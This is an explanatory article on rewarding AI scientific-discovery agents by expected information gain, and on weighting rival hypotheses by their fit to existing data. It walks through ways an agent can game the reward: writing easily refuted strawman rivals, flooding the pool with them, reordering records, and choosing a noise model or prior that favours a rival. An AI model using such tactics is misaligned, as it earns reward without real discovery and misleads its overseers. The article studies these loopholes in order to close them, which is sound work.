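# Weighting rival hypotheses by their fit to existing data when rewarding experiments

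## Rewarding an experiment for telling hypotheses apart

Automated science uses machines to form hypotheses, run experiments, and revise the hypotheses in light of the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the idea to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses in formal logic, selected experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, and then revised the probability of each hypothesis. Many systems in 2026 use a large language model for part of this work, and in some, the program that picks the experiments also writes the hypotheses.

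One natural way to reward such an agent is to give an experiment more reward the better its outcome would separate the agent's favoured hypothesis from its rivals. A rival is an alternative hypothesis precise enough to assign probabilities to experimental outcomes. But an agent that writes its own rivals can write strawmen, which are easy to refute and are included only so that refuting them earns reward. One defence is to weight every hypothesis, before the new experiment runs, by how well it predicts the data already collected.

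### The setting and its vocabulary

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes a typical task from NewtonBench, a benchmark for discovery agents. The agent tries to find a hidden physical law, which may be an altered version of gravitation. It can propose or revise a hypothesis, written as a program that returns predictions, or it can run an experiment x. In the gravitation example, x sets the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, and the environment returns the measured force as the outcome y. The agent can run only a fixed number of experiments, and its final score depends on how far its last hypothesis is from the hidden law.

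Some systems, such as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), consider rival hypotheses when choosing experiments. A small language model drafts candidate hypotheses in batches, and a larger one turns them into a primary hypothesis, several alternatives, and a list of conditions worth testing. While confidence in the primary hypothesis is low, the system looks for experiments for which the hypotheses predict different results.

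For example, suppose the favoured hypothesis is that the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them, and the rival is that it falls with the cube. The agent proposes to double the distance and check whether the force stays above three sixteenths of its old value. The force should drop to a quarter under the square law (yes) and to an eighth under the cube law (no). Suppose also that noise in the force meter makes the answer wrong one time in ten.

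The **likelihood** of an outcome is the probability a hypothesis gives it. Here the likelihood of "yes" is 0.9 under the square law and 0.1 under the cube law. The **prior** is the probability of a hypothesis before the outcome is known, say 0.5 for each law. The **posterior** is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each prior by the likelihood of the observed outcome, then rescaling the results to sum to 1. After a "yes", the square law has a posterior of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

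The **pool** is the finite set of hypotheses being compared, including the favoured one. The **weight** w of each hypothesis is its probability just before the new experiment. A weight is always a prior relative to the new experiment, and it is also a posterior relative to the existing data, D, if those data were used to compute it.

**Entropy** measures how uncertain the pool is. It is the sum of −w log₂ w over the hypotheses, where w is a hypothesis's weight, and it is measured in **bits**. Two hypotheses at 0.5 each have an entropy of 1 bit, like a coin toss, and eight equally weighted hypotheses have 3 bits. Entropy is lower when the weights are uneven, because there is less left to find out. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits, and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.08.

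### Expected information gain

An experiment's expected information gain is the average amount by which it should lower that entropy. In the example, the entropy starts at 1 bit. Whichever answer comes back, the weights move to 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits.

The same number comes out of a second formula, which shows more clearly where the gain comes from. Write M for the unknown true member of the pool, Y for the outcome nobody has yet seen, and Pᵢ for the distribution of outcomes that hypothesis i predicts. Let Q be the pool's weighted average prediction, the sum of wᵢPᵢ. Then, in a form that Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, derives,

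I(M; Y | x, D) = Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(Pᵢ ‖ Q).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is the average of log(Pᵢ(y)/Q(y)) over the outcomes y, weighted by their probabilities under Pᵢ. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different.

With equal weights, Q gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. The divergence of the square law from Q is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. By symmetry the cube law's divergence is also 0.53, so the gain, which is their weighted average, is 0.53 too. If only the weights change, to 0.8 for the square law and 0.2 for the cube law, Q's probability of "yes" rises to 0.74, closer to the square law's 0.9. The square law's divergence falls to 0.12 and the cube law's rises to 1.32, but the cube law's now has a weight of only 0.2, so the gain falls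 to 0.36 bits.

If all the hypotheses make the same prediction for an experiment, every Pᵢ equals Q and the gain is zero. Murphy notes that the gain cannot exceed the entropy of the weights, because an experiment cannot remove more uncertainty than there was. It also cannot exceed the entropy of the outcome, so a yes/no test yields at most 1 bit, however large the pool is.

The calculation assumes that one of the hypotheses in the pool is true. If the real law instead falls off with the 2.5 power of distance, the calculation still gives the test above an expected gain of 0.53 bits.

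### From Lindley to Box and Hill

The idea dates to Lindley (1956), *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, which applied Claude Shannon's measure of information, devised for communication, to experiments. The amount of information an experiment provides depends on what the experimenter knew beforehand, which Lindley expressed as a prior distribution. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

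In 1965, Hunter and Reiner proposed a simpler rule for two competing models, which doesn't require any probabilities. *Robust Discrimination Designs* describes it as fitting both models to the observations so far, then taking the next observation where the squared difference between their predictions is largest. Suppose the square law and the cube law both fit the force measured at one metre, and the bodies can only move further apart. Their predictions then differ most at one and a half metres, so the experimenter takes the next measurement there.

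*Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) dealt with research in which theory suggests several mechanisms for a phenomenon, each with its own mathematical model. According to *GPdoemd* (Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues, 2018), Box and Hill criticised the earlier rule for seeking the widest gap between predictions without regard to how uncertain those predictions were. They returned to entropy and sought the largest expected drop. Calculating this exactly involved a difficult integral, so they maximised an upper bound on it. For every pair of models, the bound multiplies the divergence between their predictions, measured in both directions, by the product of the two models' current probabilities. Those probabilities come from the observations already made, so weighting hypotheses by existing data goes back at least to 1967.

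Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, thought it strange to maximise an upper bound, and they warned that the criterion might favour experiments about hypotheses that earlier data had nearly ruled out. The probability of such a hypothesis is small, but the criterion multiplies it by a divergence that can be very large. In the worked example, the bound for the square law against the cube law at equal weights is 1.27 bits, although the pool holds only 1 bit of uncertainty. Murphy's agent similarly ranks experiments by a quick approximation that, unlike the exact gain, has no upper limit. Such an approximation may be good enough for ranking experiments, but it would be riskier as a reward, because an experiment could score highly on the strength of a hypothesis with a tiny weight if that hypothesis made a wild enough prediction.

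Meeter and colleagues also observed that when there are only two hypotheses, the product of their probabilities multiplies every experiment's score by the same amount, so the weights don't affect which experiment the Box and Hill criterion selects. They do change the size of the score, and therefore the size of the reward.

### Choosing an experiment and training an agent

Lindley, Hunter and Reiner, and Box and Hill all addressed how to choose the next experiment. Murphy's agent does this too. It keeps a weighted pool of models, some proposed by a language model, and runs the experiment that scores highest. The score has no role beyond guiding the search.

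The formula can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model this way on the game Twenty Questions. Each game started with the same 200 animals, weighted equally. A larger model, GPT-5, supplied the probability of "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each animal and question. The reward for a question was its expected information gain, given the answers so far. The trained model identified 43.3% of animals that had not been targets in training, compared with 34.0% when the reward was based only on the answer actually received, without averaging over the possible targets and answers.

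The same experiments show how much depends on the pool. In a pool made up only of mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" earns about zero, although it is an excellent question about animals in general. A model trained on 100 mammals solved 16.7% of the general animal games, against 41.3% for one trained on 100 assorted animals. (The targets it practised on changed along with the pool, so the pool may not account for the whole difference.)

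When the formula is used only to choose an experiment, it compares the options using the same pool of hypotheses. A strawman in that pool may waste an experiment, but nobody gains by putting it there. Training, however, compares whole attempts. If the agent writes the pool as part of the attempt, the pool differs between attempts, and training will favour whichever kind of pool gets more reward.

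Kriz and colleagues analyse a closely related problem. When the model being trained also supplies the probabilities used to compute the reward, each update changes both the questions it asks and how those questions are rewarded. They keep the reward standard from changing by fixing the pool of hypotheses and the source of likelihoods outside the model being trained. That works for a guessing game with a known list of animals, but it is much harder in research, where much of the agent's job is to think of hypotheses that nobody has listed.

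### The strawman loophole

Suppose the agent replaces the cube law with a strawman, the hypothesis that doubling the distance makes the force a thousand times stronger. The agent can test this by moving the bodies apart and checking whether the force has gone up, which it can do with even the crudest instrument. The probability of an increase is practically 0 under the favoured hypothesis and practically 1 under the strawman, so with equal weights the expected information gain is 1 bit.

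Comparing the square with the cube needed a careful measurement and earned 0.53 bits. The comparison with the absurd rival is easier and earns nearly twice as much. Plausibility affects the reward only through w, and equal weights set w to 0.5. Any easy test on which a rival flatly contradicts the favoured hypothesis will therefore earn the full bit, however absurd the rival is.

Larger pools of hypotheses make the problem worse when outcomes can take many values. An agent could write seven strawmen alongside one serious hypothesis, each strawman predicting a different, wildly wrong force at two metres. One measurement would then separate all eight hypotheses, for an expected gain of 3 bits.

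Waiting for the result and rewarding the drop in entropy that actually occurred does not help. The measurement refutes the strawman, the weights go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0, and the agent collects the same bit. Kriz and colleagues show that when the true hypotheses follow different probabilities from the pool's weights, the average reward based on actual outcomes equals the information gain under the correct probabilities plus the divergence between the outcomes that occur and those the pool predicts. If the strawman is never true, there is nothing to learn under the correct probabilities, so the first term is zero. The entire bit comes from the second term, an error in the pool's average prediction that the agent created when it wrote the strawman.

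### What could set the weights

The formula works with any weights that sum to 1. Olofsson and colleagues make the same point about a related criterion of their own and list several possible weightings: the probabilities of Box and Hill, weights that trade a model's fit against its number of parameters, or a pass or fail on a statistical test of fit. An agent that writes its own rival hypotheses has four main weightings to choose from.

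- Equality gives each hypothesis the same weight, which is reasonable when someone other than the agent has chosen the pool and leaves the loophole open when the agent has.
- The agent's own statement of how probable each hypothesis is would let it call the strawman an even bet and collect the full bit.
- A judge, human or machine, could rate the plausibility of each rival, in which case the agent has a reason to write rivals that sound plausible to that judge.
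- Fit to existing data sets each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gives to the observations in D, usually together with a starting probability for the hypothesis itself.

In the gravity example, suppose the agent already has twenty force measurements at various distances, and each hypothesis is weighted by how well it fits them. A rival under which force grows steeply with distance gives those measurements a tiny probability, so its weight shrinks accordingly, whatever the agent or a judge thinks of it. The cube law may fit nearly as well as the square law if the distances were all similar, and it then keeps a substantial weight. This comparison requires every hypothesis to give a definite probability to every past observation, even one whose constants nobody has measured yet.

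## Computing a weight from the data already collected

A hypothesis with no unknown constants gives every possible set of data a definite probability, but most scientific hypotheses have some. The square law, for example, fixes how force changes with distance but not how strong the force is, and the probability of twenty force readings depends on that strength. The standard remedy is to average the probability over the values the constant could take.

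### The marginal likelihood

Statisticians call these unknown constants parameters and write them as θ. Averaging over them requires a **parameter prior**, a distribution π(θ | m) over the parameters of hypothesis m that someone fixes before using the data. The **marginal likelihood**, also called the evidence, is

p(D | m) = ∫ p(D | θ, m) π(θ | m) dθ.

The calculation averages the probability of the existing data over all possible values of θ, counting each value in proportion to its prior plausibility. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) describes the result as the probability of the data that turned up, calculated before any data were available. A hypothesis without parameters needs no averaging.

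Suppose ten tosses of a coin give seven heads and three tails, in the order HHTHHTHHTH, and the pool holds three hypotheses.

- The coin is fair. Any particular sequence of ten tosses then has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.000977.
- The coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads, θ, with a uniform parameter prior, so every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The marginal likelihood is the integral of θ⁷(1 − θ)³ from 0 to 1, which equals 7! × 3! / 11!, or 1/1320, or 0.000758.
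- The coin lands heads one time in ten. The sequence has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9³, or 0.00000007.

All three numbers are small because any particular sequence of ten tosses is improbable. Only their ratios matter. To turn them into weights, multiply each by its **hypothesis prior**, the probability given to the whole hypothesis before counting its fit to the data, and rescale so that the weights sum to 1:

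wᵢ = p(mᵢ) · p(D | mᵢ) / Σⱼ p(mⱼ) · p(D | mⱼ).

With equal hypothesis priors, the weights are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Marginal likelihood | Log₂ of marginal likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.000977 | −10.00 | 0.563 |
| Unknown bias, uniform prior | 0.000758 | −10.37 | 0.437 |
| Heads one time in ten | 0.00000007 | −23.71 | 0.00004 |

A **Bayes factor** is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods on the same data. Here the fair coin's Bayes factor is 1.29 against the unknown bias and about 13,400 against the one-in-ten coin. Kass and Raftery consider a factor below 3 not worth more than a bare mention and one above 150 very strong evidence.

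The hypothesis priors don't have to be equal. Murphy uses equal priors by default but multiplies each prior by e⁻² for every free parameter in some experiments on simulated neurons. The same rule would cut the weight of the unknown-bias hypothesis from 0.437 to 0.095. A prior can also depend on description length, the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis in a fixed language.

The weights are relative to the pool, so a hypothesis that fits the data badly can still get a high weight if the others fit worse. If the pool held only a coin that lands heads one time in ten and a coin that lands heads two times in ten, the second would get a weight of 0.99, although it would produce seven or more heads in fewer than one run in a thousand. According to Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener (2018), in *Design of Experiments for Model Discrimination Hybridising Analytical and Data-Driven Approaches*,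 Buzzi-Ferraris and colleagues objected in 1990 that ranking models against each other only selects the least inaccurate one. They preferred to test each model separately against the data, so that every model could fail.

### Why averaging penalises flexible hypotheses

The unknown-bias hypothesis includes the fair coin as a special case, θ = 0.5, so its best-fitting value always fits the data at least as well as the fair coin does. In the example, the best value is θ = 0.7, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.00222, more than twice the fair coin's. If the weights used the best fit, adding parameters to a hypothesis could never lower its weight.

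The average also includes values such as θ = 0.2, at which seven heads would be very unlikely. Including them lowers the marginal likelihood to about a third of the likelihood at the best-fitting θ, so the fair coin scores slightly higher.

Another way to see the penalty is that each hypothesis has a total probability of 1 to divide among all the possible results. With a uniform prior, the unknown bias gives each number of heads from zero to ten a probability of 1/11, or 0.091. The fair coin concentrates its probability in the middle, with 0.246 on five heads, 0.117 on seven and only 0.001 on ten. Seven heads therefore favor the fair coin, but eight would favor the unknown bias by about 2 to 1, and ten would favor it by 93 to 1.

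A flexible hypothesis can still win despite the penalty if the data support it strongly enough. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the same proportion as before, the unknown bias would beat the fair coin by about 427 to 1. The size of the penalty varies from one parameter to another. It is close to zero for a parameter that hardly changes the predictions and large for one that spreads them over many outcomes, and it grows with the width of the parameter's prior.

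### The same number as a series of forecasts

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, introduced a different-looking way to assess a hypothesis, the prequential (short for "predictive sequential") approach. It goes through the observations one at a time, using the hypothesis to make a probability forecast for each from only the earlier observations. The **prequential score** is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities these forecasts gave to the actual observations.

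If the forecasts are exact Bayesian predictions, this score is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. The reason is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of the first observation, times that of the second given the first, and so on:

p(D | m) = p(y₁ | m) · p(y₂ | y₁, m) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, m).

To forecast yᵢ, a Bayesian averages p(yᵢ | θ, m) over the posterior for θ given the earlier observations. That posterior is the parameter prior times the likelihood of the earlier observations, divided by their marginal likelihood. If the observations are independent once θ is known, the forecast is therefore

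p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, m) = p(y₁, …, yᵢ | m) / p(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ | m).

Multiplying the forecasts together cancels each denominator with the numerator before it, leaving only the marginal likelihood of the full data. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the log forecasts, which is the prequential score.

The coin provides a check. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian forecast follows Laplace's rule: after h heads in n tosses, the next toss is heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). For HHTHHTHHTH, the probabilities given to the actual outcomes are

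1/2, 2/3, 1/4, 3/5, 4/6, 2/7, 5/8, 6/9, 3/10 and 7/11.

Their product is 1/1320, the same as the integral. Reordering the tosses would change the individual fractions but not the product, because the denominators always run from 2 to 11, the heads always contribute numerators 1 to 7, and the tails always contribute 1 to 3.

The fair coin scores −10 bits and the unknown bias −10.37, so the fair coin forecast these ten tosses slightly better. After the first toss, the unknown bias assigns every head a higher probability than the fair coin does, but it loses more on the three tails than it gains on the heads. Kass and Raftery point out that reading a Bayes factor as a comparison of forecasts doesn't require any of the hypotheses to be true.

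Cross-validation, a more familiar way to test predictions, holds out some observations, fits the hypothesis to the others, and scores its predictions for the ones held out. *Prequential Analysis*, the abstract of a tutorial on prequential assessment, explains that in both procedures an observation never helps to forecast itself, but in cross-validation two observations can help to forecast each other, which can make a method look better than it is. Prequential assessment avoids this because information flows in only one direction.

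Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the two procedures are nevertheless closely connected. For n observations, the log marginal likelihood is exactly the sum of n cross-validation scores, one for each p from 1 to n. Each score is the average log score from holding out every possible set of p observations and predicting each held-out observation from the remaining data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) restates the procedure as choosing the number of held-out observations at random, with every number equally likely.

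The first three tosses, HHT, are few enough to check by hand. Under the unknown bias their marginal likelihood is 1/12, or −3.585 bits.

- With all three tosses held out, each has a probability of 1/2, so the average score is −1 bit.
- With two held out, the remaining toss gives a probability of 2/3 to a match and 1/3 to a mismatch. Over the three possible pairs, the average is −1.252 bits.
- With one held out, the tail has a probability of 1/4 and each head 1/2, for an average of −1.333 bits.

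These add up to −3.585. Ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation uses only the last of the three figures. The marginal likelihood also counts predictions made from very little data. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of its terms use, on average, less than 5% of the observations.

### When the order of the data matters

Exact Bayesian forecasts can require a lot of computation, so a common shortcut is to fit the parameters to the earlier observations and predict as if the fitted values were true. Statisticians call these plug-in forecasts. They leave out the uncertainty about the parameters, and their product usually doesn't equal the marginal likelihood.

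With the coin, the simplest plug-in forecast is the proportion of heads so far. After two heads, it gives tails a probability of zero, so the first tail makes the score minus infinity. A practical program might start at 0.5 and keep every later forecast between 0.1 and 0.9. It would then give the sequence HHTHHTHHTH a probability of 0.00036. If the same tosses came in a different order, with seven heads followed by three tails, the probability would be 0.00074, and the weight of the unknown bias against the fair coin would rise from 0.27 to 0.43.

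Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti raised this objection in 1983 to the probabilities Box and Hill had used to weight models. As Olofsson and colleagues summarise it, reordering the same measurements changes the model probabilities, which goes against statistical common sense. Box and Hill applied Bayes' rule after each observation, which would amount to using the chain rule if the predictions were exact. But they approximated the predictions in the standard way, treating each model as roughly linear in its parameters near the current best fit and the uncertainty about the parameters as Gaussian.

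That probably explains the discrepancy. The best fit moves as data arrive, so each step uses a slightly different approximation of the model, and the errors may not cancel. If the model is linear, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian parameter prior, the approximation is exact and the order of the data makes no difference. The objection therefore applies to approximate updating, not to weights computed from the full marginal likelihood.

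Order can also matter if scoring starts late. A hypothesis's first few forecasts depend heavily on its parameter prior, so some statisticians use the first observations only to fit the hypothesis and score it on the rest. The original sequence starts with two heads, and if those are left unscored, the fair coin leads the unknown bias by 1.72 to 1 on the other eight tosses. If the same ten results were reordered to start with a head and a tail, the unknown bias would lead by 1.16 to 1. Fong and Holmes avoid this dependence on order by averaging the log score over every possible choice of observations to use only for fitting.

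They also show that, under mild conditions, the logarithmic score is the only one for which the order of the data never affects the total. If the order affects the weights used in a reward, an agent that keeps its own records could raise a rival's weight by listing the same measurements in a different order. Scoring the measurements in the order they were made would prevent this, and using the full marginal likelihood would make the order irrelevant.

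### What a hypothesis needs before anyone can score it

A claim in words has no marginal likelihood until it is made precise, and different ways of making it precise can give different results. If "the coin favours heads" means that the chance of heads is exactly 0.9, the ten tosses have a probability of 0.00048, about half the fair coin's. If it means that the chance lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with every value equally plausible, the marginal likelihood is 0.00134, which is higher than the fair coin's.

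Kass and Raftery test the belief that basketball players have a "hot hand", with good days and bad days. Kass collected Larry Bird's shooting record for 44 games in the 1986–87 season. Under the null hypothesis, each shot independently had the same chance of going in all season. To make the alternative equally definite, Kass and Raftery let that chance vary from game to game according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. They could then compute the probability of the same record under each hypothesis.

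A scientific law needs three things added to it.

- **A likelihood.** For the cube law, this starts with a formula that predicts the force from the masses, the distance and an unknown strength.
- **A noise model.** Real readings never match a formula exactly, so something must say how probable a miss of a given size is.
- **A parameter prior.** For the cube law this is a distribution over the unknown strength.

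The noise model can change the weights substantially. Suppose a reading misses the predicted force by 3 units. Under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 unit, the hypothesis gives that reading a very low probability density. With a standard deviation of 3 units, the density is 18 times higher. A hypothesis that fits badly can therefore gain weight if it assumes a noisier instrument, although its density on readings it predicts well falls to a third. Estimating the noise from repeated measurements, and using the same estimate for every hypothesis, would prevent the noise level from being chosen to favor one of them.

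The hypotheses must also predict the same quantity. A probability density for force and one for the logarithm of force have different units, so their ratio is meaningless until both are expressed in terms of the same variable.

A program can supply much of this. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes only the form of an equation, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off. Every hypothesis in a task uses the same likelihood family, for example Gaussian. Fixed rules set the parameter priors according to each coefficient's role. A coefficient that can have either sign gets a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one that must be positive gets the corresponding lognormal distribution. The system assumes equal hypothesis priors, computes the equations' marginal likelihoods,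 and divides each one by the total for the pool.

Murphy's agent instead has the language model set a lower and an upper bound for each parameter, with a uniform prior between them. This is easier to adapt to a new problem, but it lets the language model influence the score of a hypothesis it proposed, possibly after seeing the data.

### Estimating the integral

The coin's integral has an exact answer. Most scientific models do not have one, and a program must approximate it.

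The cheapest common method is the **Bayesian information criterion**, or BIC. It needs only the best-fitting parameter values, θ̂, the number of free parameters, C, and the number of observations, N:

BIC = −2 log p(D | θ̂, m) + C log N.

The logarithms are natural, and a lower BIC is better. The weight is proportional to the hypothesis prior times exp(−BIC/2). The factor exp(−BIC/2) is the best-fit likelihood divided by √N for each free parameter. For the unknown bias it is 0.00222 / √10, or 0.00070, compared with the exact value of 0.00076. The weights of the fair coin and the unknown bias become 0.58 and 0.42 instead of 0.56 and 0.44.

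BIC is based on approximating the likelihood as a narrow peak. The integral is then roughly the peak's height, times its width, times the prior density of the parameters at the peak. As the number of data points N grows, the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for each parameter. BIC keeps the height and the 1/√N factors, and drops the prior density and the part of the width that doesn't depend on N.

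The terms that BIC drops do not vanish as data accumulate. In any long run of tosses with 70% heads, BIC would put the marginal likelihood of the unknown bias about 13% too low. Kass and Raftery say that BIC does not give the correct Bayes factor even in very large samples. BIC can still indicate which hypothesis the data favour, because in large samples the differences between hypotheses are usually much larger than a constant error.

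These approximations are less reliable with small samples. Kass and Raftery worry about the fuller peak approximation, which keeps the width and the prior density, when there are fewer than five observations per parameter, and are usually comfortable with it above twenty. Murphy's chemistry experiments use the cruder BIC and start with three observations. BIC also penalizes every parameter equally, even one that barely affects the predictions, and it is unreliable when the data can't determine a parameter at all.

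For measurements with Gaussian errors of unknown overall size, Murphy uses the form

BIC = N log(RSS/N) + C log N,

where RSS is the sum of the squared misses, after dividing each miss by a noise scale. In the chemistry experiments that scale is 3% of the reading or 0.01, whichever is larger. With twenty readings, one extra constant adds 3.0 to the score, so it pays for itself only if it reduces the RSS by at least 14%. Murphy also tried treating the noise scale as known, which gave better predictions when there were few observations.

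The alternative is to estimate the average by simulation. For the coin, one could draw many values of θ from the uniform prior, compute θ⁷(1 − θ)³ for each, and take the mean. This works because many draws land near 0.7. With several parameters and precise data, nearly every draw fits very poorly, so the estimate depends on the few that fit well.

**Sequential Monte Carlo** avoids this problem by introducing the data gradually. In the version Murphy describes, the program raises the likelihood to a power β that rises in steps from 0, where the data have no influence, to 1, where they have full influence.

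1. The program draws a set of parameter values, called particles, from the parameter prior.
2. It increases β a little and reweights the particles by how well they fit.
3. It multiplies its running estimate of the marginal likelihood by the average reweighting factor.
4. It copies particles that fit well, discards ones that fit badly, and moves the survivors slightly at random so that they explore nearby values.
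5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until β reaches 1.

The final particles approximate the posterior for the parameters, so the program can use the chain rule directly. When a new experiment comes in, the program averages the likelihood of its result over the particles and multiplies the old marginal likelihood by that average. It doesn't have to process the earlier experiments again, so the work for K experiments grows with K instead of K². A newly proposed hypothesis has no particles yet, so the program has to process all the existing data for it.

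Unlike BIC, sequential Monte Carlo keeps the parameter prior and the true shape of the likelihood, but it takes more computing time and introduces random error. Murphy's neuron experiments use only 64 particles for the parameters, and repeated copying can leave few distinct values, which understates the uncertainty. Programming shortcuts can also add bias. One of Murphy's fitting routines moves any particle that leaves its bounds back to the boundary, which Murphy warns can distort the estimate.

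Simulation can be slower than the experiment it is meant to guide. Olofsson, Deisenroth and Misener report that an earlier simulation method took six days to compute two sets of predictions for four models with ten parameters each. A typical experiment in their field, which studies how the body processes drugs, takes one to four days.

### Weights tuned for prediction

A weight based on the marginal likelihood is a posterior probability: the chance that a hypothesis is true, given that one hypothesis in the pool is true. If none is, the weight has no such meaning. With enough data, almost all of it goes to whichever hypothesis comes closest to the real process, as Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain. They recommend **stacking** for such cases. Stacking chooses the weights that give the best combined prediction, by maximising

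(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | D without yᵢ, mₖ).

Each hypothesis is used to predict each observation from all the other observations. The weights are then chosen so that the blend of these predictions makes the observations as probable as possible on average. A hypothesis gets weight by improving the blend, even if it predicts poorly alone.

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of weight on models written by a language model. The models predicted US counties' expected annual losses from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. For each hazard, the language model wrote 250 candidate programs from a description of the problem, without seeing the data. The researchers fitted the valid programs to 20 counties and tested them on 10 more. Their version of stacking also penalized weights that were far from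 the marginal-likelihood weights.

For hurricanes, the marginal likelihood gave one model a weight of 1.000, while stacking gave its top two models 0.759 and 0.238. The combined predictions were almost equally good, with log scores of −5.983 and −5.999 on the test counties. For inland floods, the top weights were 1.000 under the marginal likelihood and 0.588 and 0.412 under stacking, and the scores were identical. Putting nearly all the weight on one model therefore did not visibly improve the predictions. With only ten test counties per hazard, though, a modest difference could easily go undetected.

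The choice matters more for a reward than it did for those predictions, because the expected information gain can't exceed the entropy of the weights. With a weight of 1.000 on one model, the entropy is practically zero, so any experiment on the hurricane models would get almost no reward. The stacking weights have an entropy of 0.82 bits, which seems more reasonable if several models predict about equally well.

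But stacking weights are not probabilities that the hypotheses are true, and using them in the formula for expected information gain can produce a reward that continues indefinitely. Murphy makes the same distinction and suggests weights tuned for prediction as an alternative for forecasting.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the pool contains only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time. After 52 heads in 100 tosses, stacking gives them weights of 0.525 and 0.475, because that blend predicts heads 52% of the time. The expected gain from another toss is then 0.53 bits. The weights stay close to one half after that toss, so the expected gain from the next one is again about 0.53 bits. An agent could keep tossing the coin and collecting about half a bit each time without ever getting closer to an answer.

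On the same data, the marginal likelihood favours the nine-in-ten coin by 6,561 to 1, just because there were four more heads than tails. The reward for the next toss would be about 0.0004 bits, so the agent has almost no incentive to keep tossing, even though nearly all the weight is now on a false hypothesis.

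## What the weight does to a strawman's reward

The expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of the weights, however the agent designs its experiment. Existing data that push a rival's weight towards zero therefore limit the agent's reward for refuting it.

### The entropy bound

The expected information gain is Σᵢ wᵢ · KL(Pᵢ ‖ Q), where Pᵢ is the prediction of hypothesis i and Q is the weighted average of all the predictions. That average contains the term wᵢPᵢ, and none of its other terms is negative, so Q(y) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(y) for every outcome y. It follows that Pᵢ(y)/Q(y) ≤ 1/wᵢ. The divergence KL(Pᵢ ‖ Q) is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it cannot exceed log₂(1/wᵢ), and

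I(M; Y | x, D) ≤ Σᵢ wᵢ log₂(1/wᵢ).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the weights. The gain reaches it only when the predictions do not overlap, so that each outcome is possible under only one hypothesis.

With one favourite and one rival, the limits are as follows.

| Weight of the rival | Odds for the favourite | Most an experiment can earn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 0.47 bits |
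| 0.01 | 99 to 1 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.001 | 999 to 1 | 0.011 bits |
| 0.000075 | 13,400 to 1 | 0.001 bits |

The last row compares the coin that lands heads one time in ten with the fair coin, after seven heads in ten tosses. Before those tosses, with equal weights, an agent could have earned almost one bit by ruling out the biased coin. Afterwards, it could earn only about 0.001 bits even from a thousand more tosses, and 0.00004 bits from a single toss.

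The same limit applies to a strawman in a larger pool. An experiment can show whether the strawman is true, which is worth at most the table's figure for its weight. The experiment can also help choose among the other hypotheses, but that is worth no more than it was without the strawman.

### Which strawmen lose their value

The bound leaves almost no reward for refuting strawmen that the existing data already contradict. Once D contains good readings at two well-separated distances, these include the rival under which doubling the distance makes the force a thousand times stronger. If its weight falls to 0.0001, the agent can earn at most 0.0015 bits by refuting it. With equal weights, refuting it earned more than the careful measurement that compares the cube law with the square law. But if the cube law has a weight of 0.3 and the square law 0.7, that measurement, with its one-in-ten error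 rate, earns 0.46 bits, about 300 times the most the agent can earn from the strawman.

A single strawman's reward stays below 0.01 bits only if the existing data strongly contradict the strawman, favouring the other hypothesis by about 1,160 to 1.

The evidence against a rival also has to be in D. A rival that conflicts with textbook physics, or with measurements that nobody entered in D, can keep its weight. So can a rival that makes the same predictions as the favourite on all the existing data and differs only where nobody has measured. If D is empty, the weights equal the hypothesis priors, and with equal priors the strawman earns its full bit again.

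### Flooding the pool

An agent can make up for the small weight of each strawman by writing many of them. If it writes a hundred, each with a marginal likelihood one hundredth of the favourite's, and all hypotheses have equal priors, then each strawman has a weight of 0.005, but together they hold half the total. The agent can then earn up to 1 bit from a single yes/no test that could refute them all. If the strawmen also predict different outcomes, it can earn up to 4.3 bits from a measurement that separates all the hypotheses.

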